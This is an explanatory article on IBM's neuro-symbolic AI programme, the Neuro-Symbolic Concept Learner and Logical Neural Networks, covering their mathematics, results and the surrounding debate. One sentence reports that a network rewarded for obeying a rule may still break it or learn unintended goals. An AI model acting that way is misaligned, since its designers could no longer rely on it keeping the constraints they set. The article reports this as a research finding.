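# IBM's neuro-symbolic AI programme and Logical Neural Networks

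## IBM's case for joining neural networks to logic, and the case against it

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbols and rules that a program can reason over. IBM Research took up the idea in the late 2010s and promoted it as a way to build systems that reason, learn from less data and make decisions people can understand. The programme became known for two systems. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL), an MIT-led system from 2019, learns visual concepts from images paired with questions and answers. In the Logical Neural Network (LNN), which IBM introduced in 2020, every neuron represents part of a logical formula.

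### Learning from examples and reasoning from rules

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁ to xₙ by weights w₁ to wₙ, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). A training program sets the weights by feeding in an example, measuring how far the network's output is from the right answer, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many times. Finding that direction requires the slope of the error with respect to each weight, so the network's operations must be smooth or nearly so. After training, the network's knowledge is stored in a long list of numbers that means very little to a human reader.

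In symbolic AI, people write down statements and a program manipulates them by fixed rules. David Cox, in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a 2020 lecture at MIT, used the word "apple" to contrast this approach with neural networks. A neural network learns to attach the label to pictures of apples. The symbolic version, which Cox took from a 1991 diagram by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is a web of named links: an apple is a kind of fruit, comes from an apple tree, has a body and a stem, is round, fits in a hand, and is red or green.

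The usual language for such statements is first-order logic, which has objects, properties, relations and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). A store of facts and rules in a form that a program can query is a knowledge base. The largest early attempt at one was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 to capture common sense, and which now holds more than 25 million axioms. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives three of the things that Cyc's builders wanted to express. Every daughter is somebody's child, parents love their children, and the sight of a loved one brings a smile. In first-order logic they might look like this:

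- ∀x ∀y: Daughter(x, y) → Child(x, y)
- ∀x ∀y: Child(x, y) → Loves(y, x)
- ∀x ∀y: Loves(y, x) ∧ Sees(y, x) → Smiles(y)

Here Daughter(x, y) means that x is a daughter of y, the arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". Given the facts Daughter(Mia, Tom) and Sees(Tom, Mia), the rules imply that Tom smiles. The first rule gives Child(Mia, Tom), the second gives Loves(Tom, Mia), and the third combines that with Sees(Tom, Mia) to give Smiles(Tom). The rules give this answer without any examples of smiling fathers, and anyone who doubts it can check the three steps to find which rule is responsible.

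The second rule causes the problem, since some people do not love their children. If someone adds the true fact that Tom does not love Mia, the knowledge base contradicts itself, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. In the same article, reprinted by Scientific American from Nature, Leslie Kaelbling, an MIT roboticist who uses symbolic methods freely, says that turning common sense into mathematics, as Cyc's builders tried to do, "is almost surely a bad idea". Raw data from cameras and microphones is even harder to capture in rules. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives the example of a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, which can be filled in 2²⁵⁶ ways. No one could write rules that say which of those images show an apple.

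Neural networks handle pictures and messy language well. The weaknesses Belle and Marcus list are mostly in areas where logic is strong. Neural networks need large amounts of data, and an expert who already knows a rule can't easily add it. Their outputs can break constraints that should always hold. They perform worse when conditions move away from those in training, and their answers come without an explanation. The hope behind neuro-symbolic AI is that each half can make up for the other's weaknesses. But a badly made combination could as easily have both sets of faults, with rules that take a lot of work to write on top of a network that nobody can inspect.

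### What IBM set out to do

The programme's home page, IBM's *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, lists three goals:

- to solve much harder problems;
- to learn with "dramatically less data", in the end for a large number of tasks and not just one;
- to provide "inherently understandable and controllable decisions and actions".

IBM Research's topic page *Neuro-symbolic AI* calls the approach "a pathway to achieve artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can reason and carry its knowledge from one situation to another as well as people do. IBM describes the effort as "revolution rather than evolution", and as the construction of new paradigms instead of a "superficial synthesis" of the old ones. It acknowledges several obstacles, namely incomplete or imperfect knowledge, the computation needed to reason at scale, and the difficulty of semantic parsing, which means turning a sentence into a formal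 query or a small program. Its test cases included question answering, financial trading and mathematics.

The first strand of the work came from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. SiliconANGLE's *Could neuro-symbolic AI become a household phrase in 2020?* (2020) traces IBM's interest to Cox, a former Harvard professor who became the lab's director. In the MIT lecture, Cox placed neuro-symbolic methods on a road from "narrow" AI, which does one task in one domain, through "broad" AI, which handles many tasks and can explain itself, to general AI, which he dated to 2050 and beyond. Across the lecture's papers, which run from 2018 to 2020, the researchers specified less and less in advance. For the 2018 system they specified both properties, such as colour, and their values, such as red. A year later, NS-CL could learn new values without help. In May 2020 Sriram Raghavan, a vice president of IBM Research,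 told SiliconANGLE that neuro-symbolic AI would be "the linchpin of how we advance AI". He was speaking at an event for which SiliconANGLE's video arm was IBM's paid media partner.

IBM's own laboratories developed a second strand under Alexander Gray, the vice president for AI foundations. Gray, Luus and colleagues (2020) published the founding paper on Logical Neural Networks (LNNs) that June, with contributors from IBM sites in the United States, Africa and India. An LNN is meant to be neural and symbolic at once, unlike the MIT-led systems, which connect separate neural and symbolic parts. IBM's slogan for it was "Neural = Symbolic". In the slides *Neural=Symbolic*, Riegel (2021) gave the commercial motive, which was that industry wanted models that perform well and are still "interpretable, verifiable" and easy to adapt to a new problem.

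The programme was at its most visible in 2022. IBM held a workshop with nine sessions on 18 and 19 January, and in its summary of the event described LNNs as the core of its neuro-symbolic research. It made large claims, including "full explainability by construction", and a session on learning with less set targets of ten times less computation and, for systems that learn many tasks, ten times less data. A summer school followed in August. For a second workshop, in January 2023, IBM worded its aims more carefully: "we hypothesize" that human knowledge in symbolic form can help a system learn with less, that reasoning can help it generalise, and that readable knowledge with step-by-step explanation can help make it explainable. The later wording seems more accurate, since these were also research questions in 2022.

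IBM also released open-source code for the programme. IBM Research's *Toolkit* sorts the repositories into eight categories, starting with LNNs, followed by language processing, knowledge bases, learning with less, sequential decisions, work with a human in the loop, datasets, and a miscellaneous group that ranges from voting rules to graph networks. The breadth is impressive, but it makes the programme hard to judge as a whole. Many of the entries are components of larger pipelines, and some have little visible connection to logic.

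IBM's neuro-symbolic work is now a scattering of research beside its main AI business, which centres on language models, including its own Granite family. The topic page still carries the language about general intelligence and lists papers up to 2025, including one on computer hardware for neuro-symbolic systems, one on links between planning and reinforcement learning, and one on "Neural Reasoning Networks". The last of these has its own code library, IBM's *torchlogic*, which uses a weighted real-valued logic and keeps the motto that neural and symbolic operations should be the same computation. It looks like a descendant of the LNN idea, made to run efficiently on graphics processors. The topic page doesn't mention Granite, so it is unclear how far the logic work feeds into IBM's language models. IBM Research's *IBM at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) lists foundation models (large general-purpose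 networks) first among its topics for the December conference. "Knowledge and reasoning" is further down the list, and "neuro-symbolic" does not appear on it. The joint lab shows a similar drift, as the "All Work" section of MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Neuro-Symbolic AI* opens with two items on large language models.

The LNN code seems to have become inactive. RepositoryStats' *IBM / LNN*, a third-party tracker, dates the repository to November 2021. In January 2025 it listed 21 open issues and 109 commits (recorded changes), the last of them about a year old. It is unclear whether IBM has worked on the code since then, though the company's toolkit page still has installation instructions.

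### Is logic needed at all?

IBM's programme rests on the premise that neural networks will not reason reliably without added logic. Many researchers agree. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence, the vast majority said no, according to Scientific American. The poll measured opinion and came before the results of 2026.

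"The bitter lesson", a short essay that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 2019, is the best-known argument against combining neural networks with logic. Sutton observed that researchers since the 1950s had kept trying to build human insight into their programs, and that methods based on search and learning had kept overtaking those programs as computing power grew. Sutton, who later won the Turing Award, repeated the point to Nature in 2025, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, and said that adding a symbolic, more hand-made element "is probably a mistake".

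A common reply is that Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves, but this only partly answers the argument.

The tree comes from the rules of chess, and searching it is one of the two methods that Sutton recommends. He objects to human advice on how to play well. A system can contain many symbols without any such advice, and much of the dispute comes from treating symbols and advice as the same thing.

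Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then chief AI scientist at Meta, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. One technical reason for thinking so is that neural networks are trained by measuring how a small change in each weight affects the error. A classical rule either fires or does not, so a small change usually has no effect and gives no indication of which way to adjust the weight. IBM designed LNNs with this difficulty in mind. They use real-valued logic, in which a statement's truth can be any number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and IBM's *FOL-LNN*, the toolkit page for the method, describes the model as differentiable from end to end. The claim of incompatibility therefore looks too strong if it means that such networks can't be built, but only tests can show whether they learn as well as ordinary ones.

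Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who spoke at IBM's 2022 workshop, is among the most vocal defenders of the premise. Belle and Marcus argue that logical reasoning depends on operations such as substituting one symbol for another, or inferring "A is larger than C" from "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C". These operations have to work for any A, B and C, including ones that never appeared in training. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, may do well on familiar problems but poorly on slight variations. Belle and Marcus conclude that a solver separate from the language model is unavoidable. They cite a 2022 study of planning and two studies from 2025, by researchers at Apple and Salesforce, in which language models had trouble carrying out long procedures exactly.

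They think neuro-symbolic AI is likely necessary for progress but not sufficient. They also report a problem that bears directly on IBM's hopes for control. A network rewarded in training for obeying a rule may still break it afterwards, or learn something other than what its designers intended.

### Language models with symbolic tools

While this argument went on, engineers found a simpler way to combine the two kinds of AI, which was to leave the network unchanged and give it a symbolic program to use. In Program-Aided Language models, a language model turns a question into Python code, the computer runs the code, and the model puts the result back into words. Logic-LM does much the same with logical formulas and a solver. When asked for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, ChatGPT could use its link to Wolfram Alpha to get the number from a database instead of generating it.

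All of these depend on semantic parsing, the translation step that IBM had named as an obstacle, and early language models were bad at it. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus described asking GPT-3 to translate a sentence about touching a blue object in the capital of France into Cyc's formal language. The output looked right at first but contained crucial errors. One of them made the date the thing touching the object, so even a solver that reasoned correctly would have started from wrong premises.

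Mathematics shows how far this has changed. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and a few hours later OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, too, the formulas differ only in their signs. The determinant can be computed quickly, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of the table's size n. Valiant conjectured that no such method exists for the permanent. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent needs at least 2^(C(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant C. This eventually exceeds any fixed power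 nᵏ, because nᵏ equals 2^(k log n) and C(log n)^(4/3) outgrows k log n whatever k is. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still settles the conjecture.

Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a formal language for mathematics with a program that checks that each step follows from the ones before. According to the science reporter 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and converted the argument into Lean. GPT-3 had failed to convert a single sentence into formal language. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the Lean versions certify the proofs considerably beyond what a journal would normally ask for.

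Someone on Sutton's side can fairly argue that the hard part was finding the argument, and that a neural network found it. The network also didn't follow the leading human programme for this problem, Geometric Complexity Theory, which draws on algebraic geometry and representation theory. Fortnow notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. It relies in part on diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field. Lean contains rules of inference but no guidance on which proof to try, so it is much more like the rules of chess than a grandmaster's tips. Aaronson also reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. They credit its main ideas entirely to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra model, and verified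 the work themselves.

Marcus's side can answer this without redefining its terms, because Belle and Marcus had already counted AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model feeds a search through Lean proofs, as neuro-symbolic. Lean is purely symbolic AI. People wrote its rules and it learns nothing, which is why its check gives much stronger assurance than a network's claim that its own proof is correct. The case would be stronger if the checker had also guided the search, as it does in AlphaProof, because logic would then have helped to find the proof as well as certify it.

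The prover is neural and the checker is symbolic, so both sides can claim the result, though each must also concede a point. Belle and Marcus call the mathematical reasoning of language models brittle and unreliable, but their evidence, from 2022 to 2025, is now out of date. Sutton's warning is still good advice about what to put inside a learning system, but it is a weak argument against all hand-made symbolic parts, because much of mathematicians' confidence in these proofs comes from the checker. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "neuro-symbolic" means. Belle and Marcus leave open whether a language model with a Python interpreter is neuro-symbolic in the same sense as one with a logic solver. If it is, most of the leading AI products qualify, and the term no longer describes a rival approach.

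The outcome is awkward for IBM because a language model that hands its work to a separate proof checker is close to the "superficial synthesis" the company wanted to get beyond. Yet this combination has, without any logic in the neurons, solved much harder problems, which was the first of IBM's three goals. This success does not show that the other two goals have been met. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, so they are no evidence that a system can learn from little. A Lean certificate shows that a theorem is true but not why the network tried that approach, so there is still a place for a system whose own workings people can read.

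## The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner: answering questions about images

NS-CL was an early attempt at a system whose workings people can read. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) designed it to show each step from a picture and a question to an answer. IBM's role was modest. Three of the five authors, including lead author Jiayuan Mao, were at MIT, and Pushmeet Kohli was at DeepMind. Only Chuang Gan was at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which was one of several funders.

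Most of the pictures come from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in various colours, sizes and materials. Answering its questions takes several steps, such as picking out objects by colour, following a spatial relation, counting and comparing. Four of the same authors had worked on NS-VQA, a 2018 system that answered CLEVR questions by running a program over a list of objects. NS-VQA scored slightly higher than NS-CL later did, but it needed training scenes with every object's properties marked and about 200 questions paired with the correct program. NS-CL was meant to learn without the marked scenes or the programs.

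### One question, step by step

One question in the paper asks whether the red object to the left of the green cube has the same shape as the purple matte thing. An object detector, Mask R-CNN, draws a box around each of the four objects in the scene, and a second network, ResNet-34, turns each box into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector also includes numbers for the whole picture, because "big" and "left" depend on what else is there.

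NS-CL then has a small network for each attribute, such as colour or shape. The one for shape, ShapeOf, converts an object's vector oᵢ into a new vector that should reflect only its shape. The word "cube" has a vector of its own, v_Cube, and the system compares the two:

Pr(object i is a cube) = σ((⟨ShapeOf(oᵢ), v_Cube⟩ − γ) / τ)

The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant γ is the similarity at which the probability is one half, and τ controls how sharply the probability rises from there. With made-up values of γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 gives σ(3), or about 0.95, and a similarity of 0 gives about 0.12. The full formula sums this comparison over all the attributes, weighting each by how far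 "cube" belongs to it. Relations such as "left" work the same way, on the joined vectors of two objects.

Meanwhile the semantic parser, another neural network, turns the question into a program:

AEQuery(Shape, Filter(Red, Relate(Left, Filter(Green Cube, Scene))), Filter(Purple Matte, Scene))

Scene returns all the objects. Filter keeps those with a given property, and Relate finds those in a given relation to an object. AEQuery checks whether two objects have the same value of an attribute, and Query returns the value of one object's attribute, such as "cube".

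The program runs from the inside out, and each operation passes on a probability for every object instead of a firm choice. Suppose the four objects score 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 and 0.03 on "green cube". Filter gives each object the smaller of its incoming probability and its score. Every object starts at 1, so the scores pass through unchanged here. Relate needs a single object to start from, so the executor converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and divides by the total of the odds. The second object's probability is now 0.998. For each object i, Relate multiplies the probability that each object j is the green cube by the probability that i is to the left of j, then adds up the products. Another Filter then picks out the red object.

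The other branch of the program finds the purple matte thing. For every pair of objects, AEQuery then multiplies the probability that they are the two in question by the probability that their shapes match, and adds up the products. In the paper's example, the answer was "no", with a probability of 0.98. All the logic is in this executor, outside the neural networks.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

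The probabilities are there mainly for training, because they let the usual gradient method work back through the program to the vision network.

The parser is harder to train because it has to choose between separate programs, with no gradient between them. Mao and colleagues used REINFORCE, a trial-and-reward method. The parser proposes a program, the executor runs it, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the rewarded programs more likely. Later in training, the team switched to running every possible program and keeping all those that gave the right answer. Some of these programs misread the question but still answer correctly, because in a given scene the red object left of the sphere may also be the red object left of the cube. The team therefore weighted each program by the probability the parser already gave it. A misreading gives wrong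 answers in other scenes, so it gradually becomes less likely.

Vision and parser depend on each other, since neither gets a useful signal while the other is guessing. The way round this was a curriculum in four stages:

1. questions about single objects, in scenes of up to three objects;
2. questions about relations, with the object concepts frozen;
3. the full range of questions, with all of the vision part frozen;
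4. fine-tuning of everything together.

During the training curriculum, scenes grow from three objects to ten and questions gradually get longer. When the team dropped the gradual growth in scene size, the vision part did no better than random guessing, and when it dropped the gradual growth in question length, the joint training did not converge.

### Results on CLEVR

The most striking result concerns learning from less data, one of IBM's stated goals. The two main competing models, MAC and TbD, are neural networks that attend to different parts of the image in several steps.

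| System | Accuracy with 10% of training images | Accuracy with all training images |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| MAC | 67.3% | 98.9% |
| TbD | 54.2% | 99.1% |

People score 92.6% on these questions, so the systems' scores differed little when they were trained on all the data. When they were trained on a tenth of it, NS-CL was more than 30 points ahead.

NS-CL's object detector seems to explain little of its advantage over MAC and TbD. When Mao and colleagues gave those two models the outlines of the objects, their scores rose by only about a point, to 68.4% and 55.0%. The researchers attribute the gap to counting and comparing, which MAC and TbD must learn from examples but NS-CL has built in. This is convincing, but it makes NS-CL's advantage less general than it looks, because people wrote into it by hand part of what the other models had to learn from data.

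Three further tests measured how well the learning carries over to new material. In the larger-scene test, NS-CL trained on scenes of fewer than six objects and on short questions, then scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of any size. TbD dropped from 98.8% to 91.9%. In the new-colour test, NS-CL trained without purple objects, then learned purple from 100 images. It scored 93.9% on scenes containing purple, 6.1 points ahead of TbD. In both tests the parser had already trained on the full dataset, so the results reflect vision and execution, not the understanding of unfamiliar sentences.

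The result on CLEVR-CoGenT, which tests new combinations of colour and shape, calls for more caution. In the training scenes, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test scenes swap the two sets of colours. When NS-CL learned its concepts directly from the training scenes, it judged shape by colour and did badly after the swap. The team reached 98.9% by starting from pretrained, frozen attribute networks. This shows that the concepts recombine well once colour and shape are separate, but the system did not learn to separate them from the training scenes alone. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, later methods reduced failures on CoGenT without eliminating them.

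### What people supplied, and the test on photographs

The paper describes NS-CL as learning with no annotations on images, which is true of colours and shapes but not of the whole system. The object detector was first trained on 4,000 CLEVR images with a box marked around each object. People also wrote the list of 13 operations, the code that carries them out, and the list of words that name concepts. The team added a new type of question, asking how many objects are to the left of another, because the original set taught spatial relations poorly. ResNet-34 had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but without this training, accuracy on CLEVR fell by less than a percentage point.

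Such help is easy to get for computer-drawn scenes, since the program that draws them has the position of every object. NS-CL also worked on scenes from the video game Minecraft, where it scored 93.3% against 87.7% for NS-VQA, even though NS-VQA had the fuller labels. Minecraft objects often hide one another, and the researchers think badly placed boxes gave NS-VQA wrong labels to learn from.

On VQS, a set of everyday photographs with questions in natural language, NS-CL lost the large advantage it had on CLEVR and did about as well as MAC and a simple network that scores each candidate answer. The team also replaced the learned parser with an existing grammar-based one for this test. They left general question answering about photographs to future work.

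### Does the trace give the real reasons?

Mao and colleagues write that NS-CL "enjoys full interpretability", and one of its failures shows why. When asked about a big box to the left of a blue metal cylinder, NS-CL stopped at the first operation because it could find no such cylinder. Anyone checking its list of objects would see a small blue cylinder wrongly marked as rubber. An ordinary network would have given an answer without showing where the mistake was.

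But a trace can mislead if its words do not match the concepts the system has learned. Filter(Red) selects objects that are close to a vector named "Red", and training on answers does not guarantee that this vector picks out red things. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study reasoning shortcuts, in which a system fits the training answers as well as possible using unintended concepts.

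*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a system that looks at pairs of handwritten digits and learns only from their sums. Its training set has two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The system could read the digits correctly, but it could also misread every digit and still get both sums right. If it read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, it would compute 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

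More varied training data can rule out these misreadings. If the training set also includes 5 + 5 = 10, the model must read the 5 as 5, which settles the 4, and 5 + 3 = 8 then settles the 3 and the 2. In general, let g be the true concepts in an example, β(g) the answer that the rules give for them, and α a way of misreading concepts. Training cannot rule out a misreading if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every example. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. If two concepts can be swapped without breaking any rule, the model cannot learn from the answers which is which.

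In 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, some models gave right answers while misidentifying what was in the images. The researchers measured results by F1 score, which combines the share of given answers that are right with the share of right answers found. On a digit-sum task with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs in the training set, one method scored 99.3% on the sums and 0.2% on the digits. On real driving scenes, another scored 71.4% on what the car should do and 39.4% on what was in front of it.

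This does no harm if only the answers matter, but it damages explanations and any later use of the concepts. A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops for both, but its explanation is wrong. An ambulance that uses the same concepts and is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency could drive on when there are people in the road.

None of these experiments tested NS-CL, and there are good reasons to expect it to do better on CLEVR. Many CLEVR questions have a concept as their answer, so if NS-CL had swapped cubes and spheres, it would get "What shape is the red object?" wrong, whereas a sum doesn't show which digits were added. NS-CL also processes each object separately and learns from many kinds of question at once. In the 2023 experiments, separate processing removed the shortcuts when the data covered every combination, and training on sums and products together raised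 the digit scores to 98% or more.

The best evidence is a direct check by Mao and colleagues, who compared the learned concepts with the true properties of objects in CLEVR scenes outside the training set and found them about 99% accurate. Accuracy was lower for spatial relations. They attribute this to CLEVR having no direct questions about how two objects are positioned relative to each other. The theory of shortcuts would predict errors in such a case.

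The claim of transparency holds up well for object properties in CLEVR but is much weaker elsewhere. The CoGenT system that judged shape by colour had in effect learned a shortcut. In one VQS example, NS-CL gave the right answer while pointing to a dish instead of a cake, and someone could spot this mistake in the trace only by comparing it with the photograph. For VQS, the paper shows sample pictures of the learned concepts but gives no accuracy figure for them, which would require people to label the photographs.

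Marconato and colleagues review about ten remedies in their 2025 overview and find none that suits every case. Labelling the concepts works best, but it is expensive and loses much of the appeal of learning from answers alone. A cheaper check is to train several copies of a system and see where their concepts disagree. Those concepts may be wrong, but the check can miss errors because the copies may all learn the same wrong concept.

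### From pictures to robots

The research behind NS-CL continued, increasingly outside IBM. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, describe a family of systems that extend the idea to video, three-dimensional scenes, human movement and robots. The three authors were by then at the University of Pennsylvania, MIT and Stanford. (They give NS-CL's lead with 10% of the data as 14%, which does not match the gap of about 30 points in the 2019 paper.)

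Each concept now consists of parameters, a short program and one or more neural networks. "Orange" takes one object as a parameter, and "left of" takes two. An action such as "put left of" also has a condition that must hold beforehand (the robot is holding x), a condition that should hold afterwards (x is left of y), and a network that controls the movement. One of the systems can predict what would happen in a video if someone removed a red block. Another guides a robot arm using visual concepts from NS-CL-style training, and learns only the movements.

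The authors acknowledge that many of these systems still rely on a predefined list of operations, that people still design the curriculum, and that each system works in its own domain and shares little with the others. To handle new concepts, some researchers now use a large language model to translate the question into a program and create a symbol for any new word.

General vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, have reduced the need for a specialised system. *NePTune* (2025) reports that one such model, InternVL2.5, scored 90.25% on CLEVR without training for the task, a little below the human score. The NePTune system, which combines the same model with Python programs, scored 92.65%. Neuro-symbolic systems trained on CLEVR still scored higher, at about 99.5%. InternVL2.5 dates from late 2024, and the much stronger models of 2026 have probably narrowed that gap.

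Language models can also do some of the work that NS-CL's makers did by hand. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), language models write the reasoning rules for a system that answers questions about images. When Gemini 3 wrote the rules, accuracy on CLEVR was close to 100%. This appears to test rule-writing rather than vision, but rule-writing was one of the most laborious parts of the approach.

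## How a Logical Neural Network reasons and learns

NS-CL keeps its logic in a hand-written executor outside the neural networks, whereas in an LNN the neurons carry out the logic. This idea dates back to the first artificial neurons, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943 as logic gates. A unit that adds two inputs of 0 or 1 computes "and" if it fires when the total exceeds 1.5, and "or" if it fires when the total exceeds 0.5. Later researchers gave neurons adjustable weights and smooth outputs so that networks could learn. According to Riegel, this broke the link with classical logic. In the founding paper, *Logical Neural Networks*, Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020) tried to restore the link while keeping the ability to learn.

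### From a formula to a network

The LNN for the formula (a ∧ b) → c, "if a and b, then c", has five neurons: one each for a, b and c, one for "and" and one for "implies". Adding the formula c → d requires two more, for d and for the new "implies". Both formulas share the neuron for c, so the network can use whatever it infers about c from one formula when it processes the other.

Every neuron holds a lower bound L and an upper bound U on how true its statement is. If nothing is known about a statement, its bounds start at L = 0 and U = 1. Many databases instead treat any statement they do not contain as false.

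A threshold α, which is more than one half and at most 1, sets how close to 1 a value must be to count as true. It gives four main states:

| State | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| True | α or more | α or more |
| False | 1 − α or less | 1 − α or less |
| Unknown | 1 − α or less | α or more |
| Contradiction | above the upper bound | below the lower bound |

With α = 0.8, a statement with bounds of 0.9 and 1 is true, and one with bounds of 0.1 and 0.95 is unknown. Bounds of 0.7 and 1 fit none of the four states. Riegel and colleagues add weaker labels for such statements, and this one is "more true than not".

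### "And" and "implies" with numbers in between

Real-valued logics all agree with classical logic when every value is 0 or 1, but they differ from one another for values in between. Suppose x is 0.8 true and y is 0.7 true. Gödel logic takes the smaller value, so "x and y" is 0.7. Product logic multiplies the two values, which gives 0.56. Łukasiewicz logic computes x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, which gives 0.5.

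LNNs can use any of these, but the founding paper concentrates on a weighted form of Łukasiewicz logic, whose formulas are straight lines cut off at 0 and 1. An odd side effect is that a half-true statement joined to itself by "and" comes out completely false, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

The weighted "and" of statements with truth values x₁ to xₙ is

f(β − w₁(1 − x₁) − … − wₙ(1 − xₙ))

and the weighted "x implies y" is

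f(1 − β + w_x(1 − x) + w_y·y)

Here f replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The term 1 − x₁ is how far the first statement falls short of full truth, and the weight w₁, which can't be negative, sets how much that shortfall matters. A weight of 2 has the same effect as writing the statement twice. The bias β shifts the result up or down. When β and all the weights are 1, the formulas reduce to ordinary Łukasiewicz logic.

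Multiplying out the "and" formula gives f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), with b = β − (w₁ + … + wₙ). This has the same form as an ordinary neuron, so standard training methods can work on it.

### One rule, forwards and backwards

Suppose the rule "x implies y" is at least 0.9 true and x is at least 0.8 true. With weights and bias of 1, the rule's value is 1 − x + y, up to a maximum of 1. For that to reach 0.9, y must be at least x − 0.1. Since x is at least 0.8, y is at least 0.7. The doubt about the rule (0.1) and the doubt about x (0.2) add up. Doubt also accumulates along a chain of rules, so five rules that are each 0.9 true, starting from a fact with truth value 1, guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 0.5 true.

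Halving the weight on x halves the effect of the doubt about x and raises the bound on y to 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. A smaller weight gives a stronger conclusion because the conclusion then depends less on x. At a weight of zero, x has no effect, and the rule gives y a truth value of at least 0.9.

With equal weights again, if other evidence caps y at 0.4, the lower bound of 0.7 exceeds the upper bound by 0.3, so y is in contradiction. The network also reasons backwards, from y to x. If y is at most 0.4 and the rule is at least 0.9 true, then x is at most 1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5. This conflicts with the original 0.8, again by 0.3. The rule, the fact about x or the cap on y could be wrong, and the bounds do not show which.

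A contradiction would spoil a whole classical knowledge base, but here it begins as a measurable gap at particular neurons, which helps when some of the knowledge is faulty. The gap can still spread. Another pass would use the crossed bounds to compute a new lower bound for the rule, 1 − 0.5 + 0.7, capped at 1, so the conflict would make the rule look more certain than before. Riegel and colleagues describe the option of stopping inference when a contradiction appears and adjusting the network there.

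### The two passes

Inference alternates between an upward and a downward pass. The upward pass starts at the propositions and computes bounds for each larger formula from those of its parts. The downward pass starts at the complete formulas, which the designer has usually marked as true, and works back to the propositions. It covers classical inferences, such as y from x and "x implies y", or "not x" from "not y" and the same rule. Any proposition can therefore serve as the question or as part of the evidence, whereas an ordinary network usually has fixed outputs.

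When several formulas give bounds for the same proposition, its neuron normally keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, so a new result can tighten them but never loosen them. Since a lower bound can't rise above 1 and an upper bound can't fall below 0, the passes can't go back and forth for ever. Riegel and colleagues prove that for propositional logic, which has no variables or quantifiers, the bounds settle to within any chosen tolerance in finite time.

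For first-order logic, each neuron keeps a table of cases. Under the rule from the Cyc example, Child(x, y) → Loves(y, x), if the Child table has a row for Mia and Tom, the network creates a matching row at the "implies" neuron and another in the Loves table. It treats each row as a separate proposition. Where two predicates share a variable, the network matches their rows by name, much as a database joins two tables. "For all" takes the minimum over the rows, and "there exists" takes the maximum.

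These tables can become enormous, since a rule with three variables and 1,000 objects has up to a billion rows. Riegel and colleagues therefore compute only the rows relevant to a query, which can leave the bounds on quantified statements looser than necessary. The 2020 version also had no functions, such as "the mother of x", and no equality, so it had to assume that two names never refer to the same object. The convergence proof does not extend to first-order logic, where new rows can keep appearing. Khan's *Inventing What's Beyond Research* (2021) listed reasoning beyond such case-by-case tables as future work.

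### Learning without losing the logic

Training can adjust the weights, the biases and, if the designer allows it, the bounds on facts and rules. It minimises

E + Σₖ max(0, Lₖ − Uₖ)

where E is the usual prediction error and the sum runs over all neurons. A neuron adds to the sum only if its bounds have crossed. In the example above, y adds 0.3. Lowering the rule's bound from 0.9 to 0.6 would remove this, because y would then only have to be at least 0.4. Lowering the bound on x from 0.8 to 0.5 would do the same.

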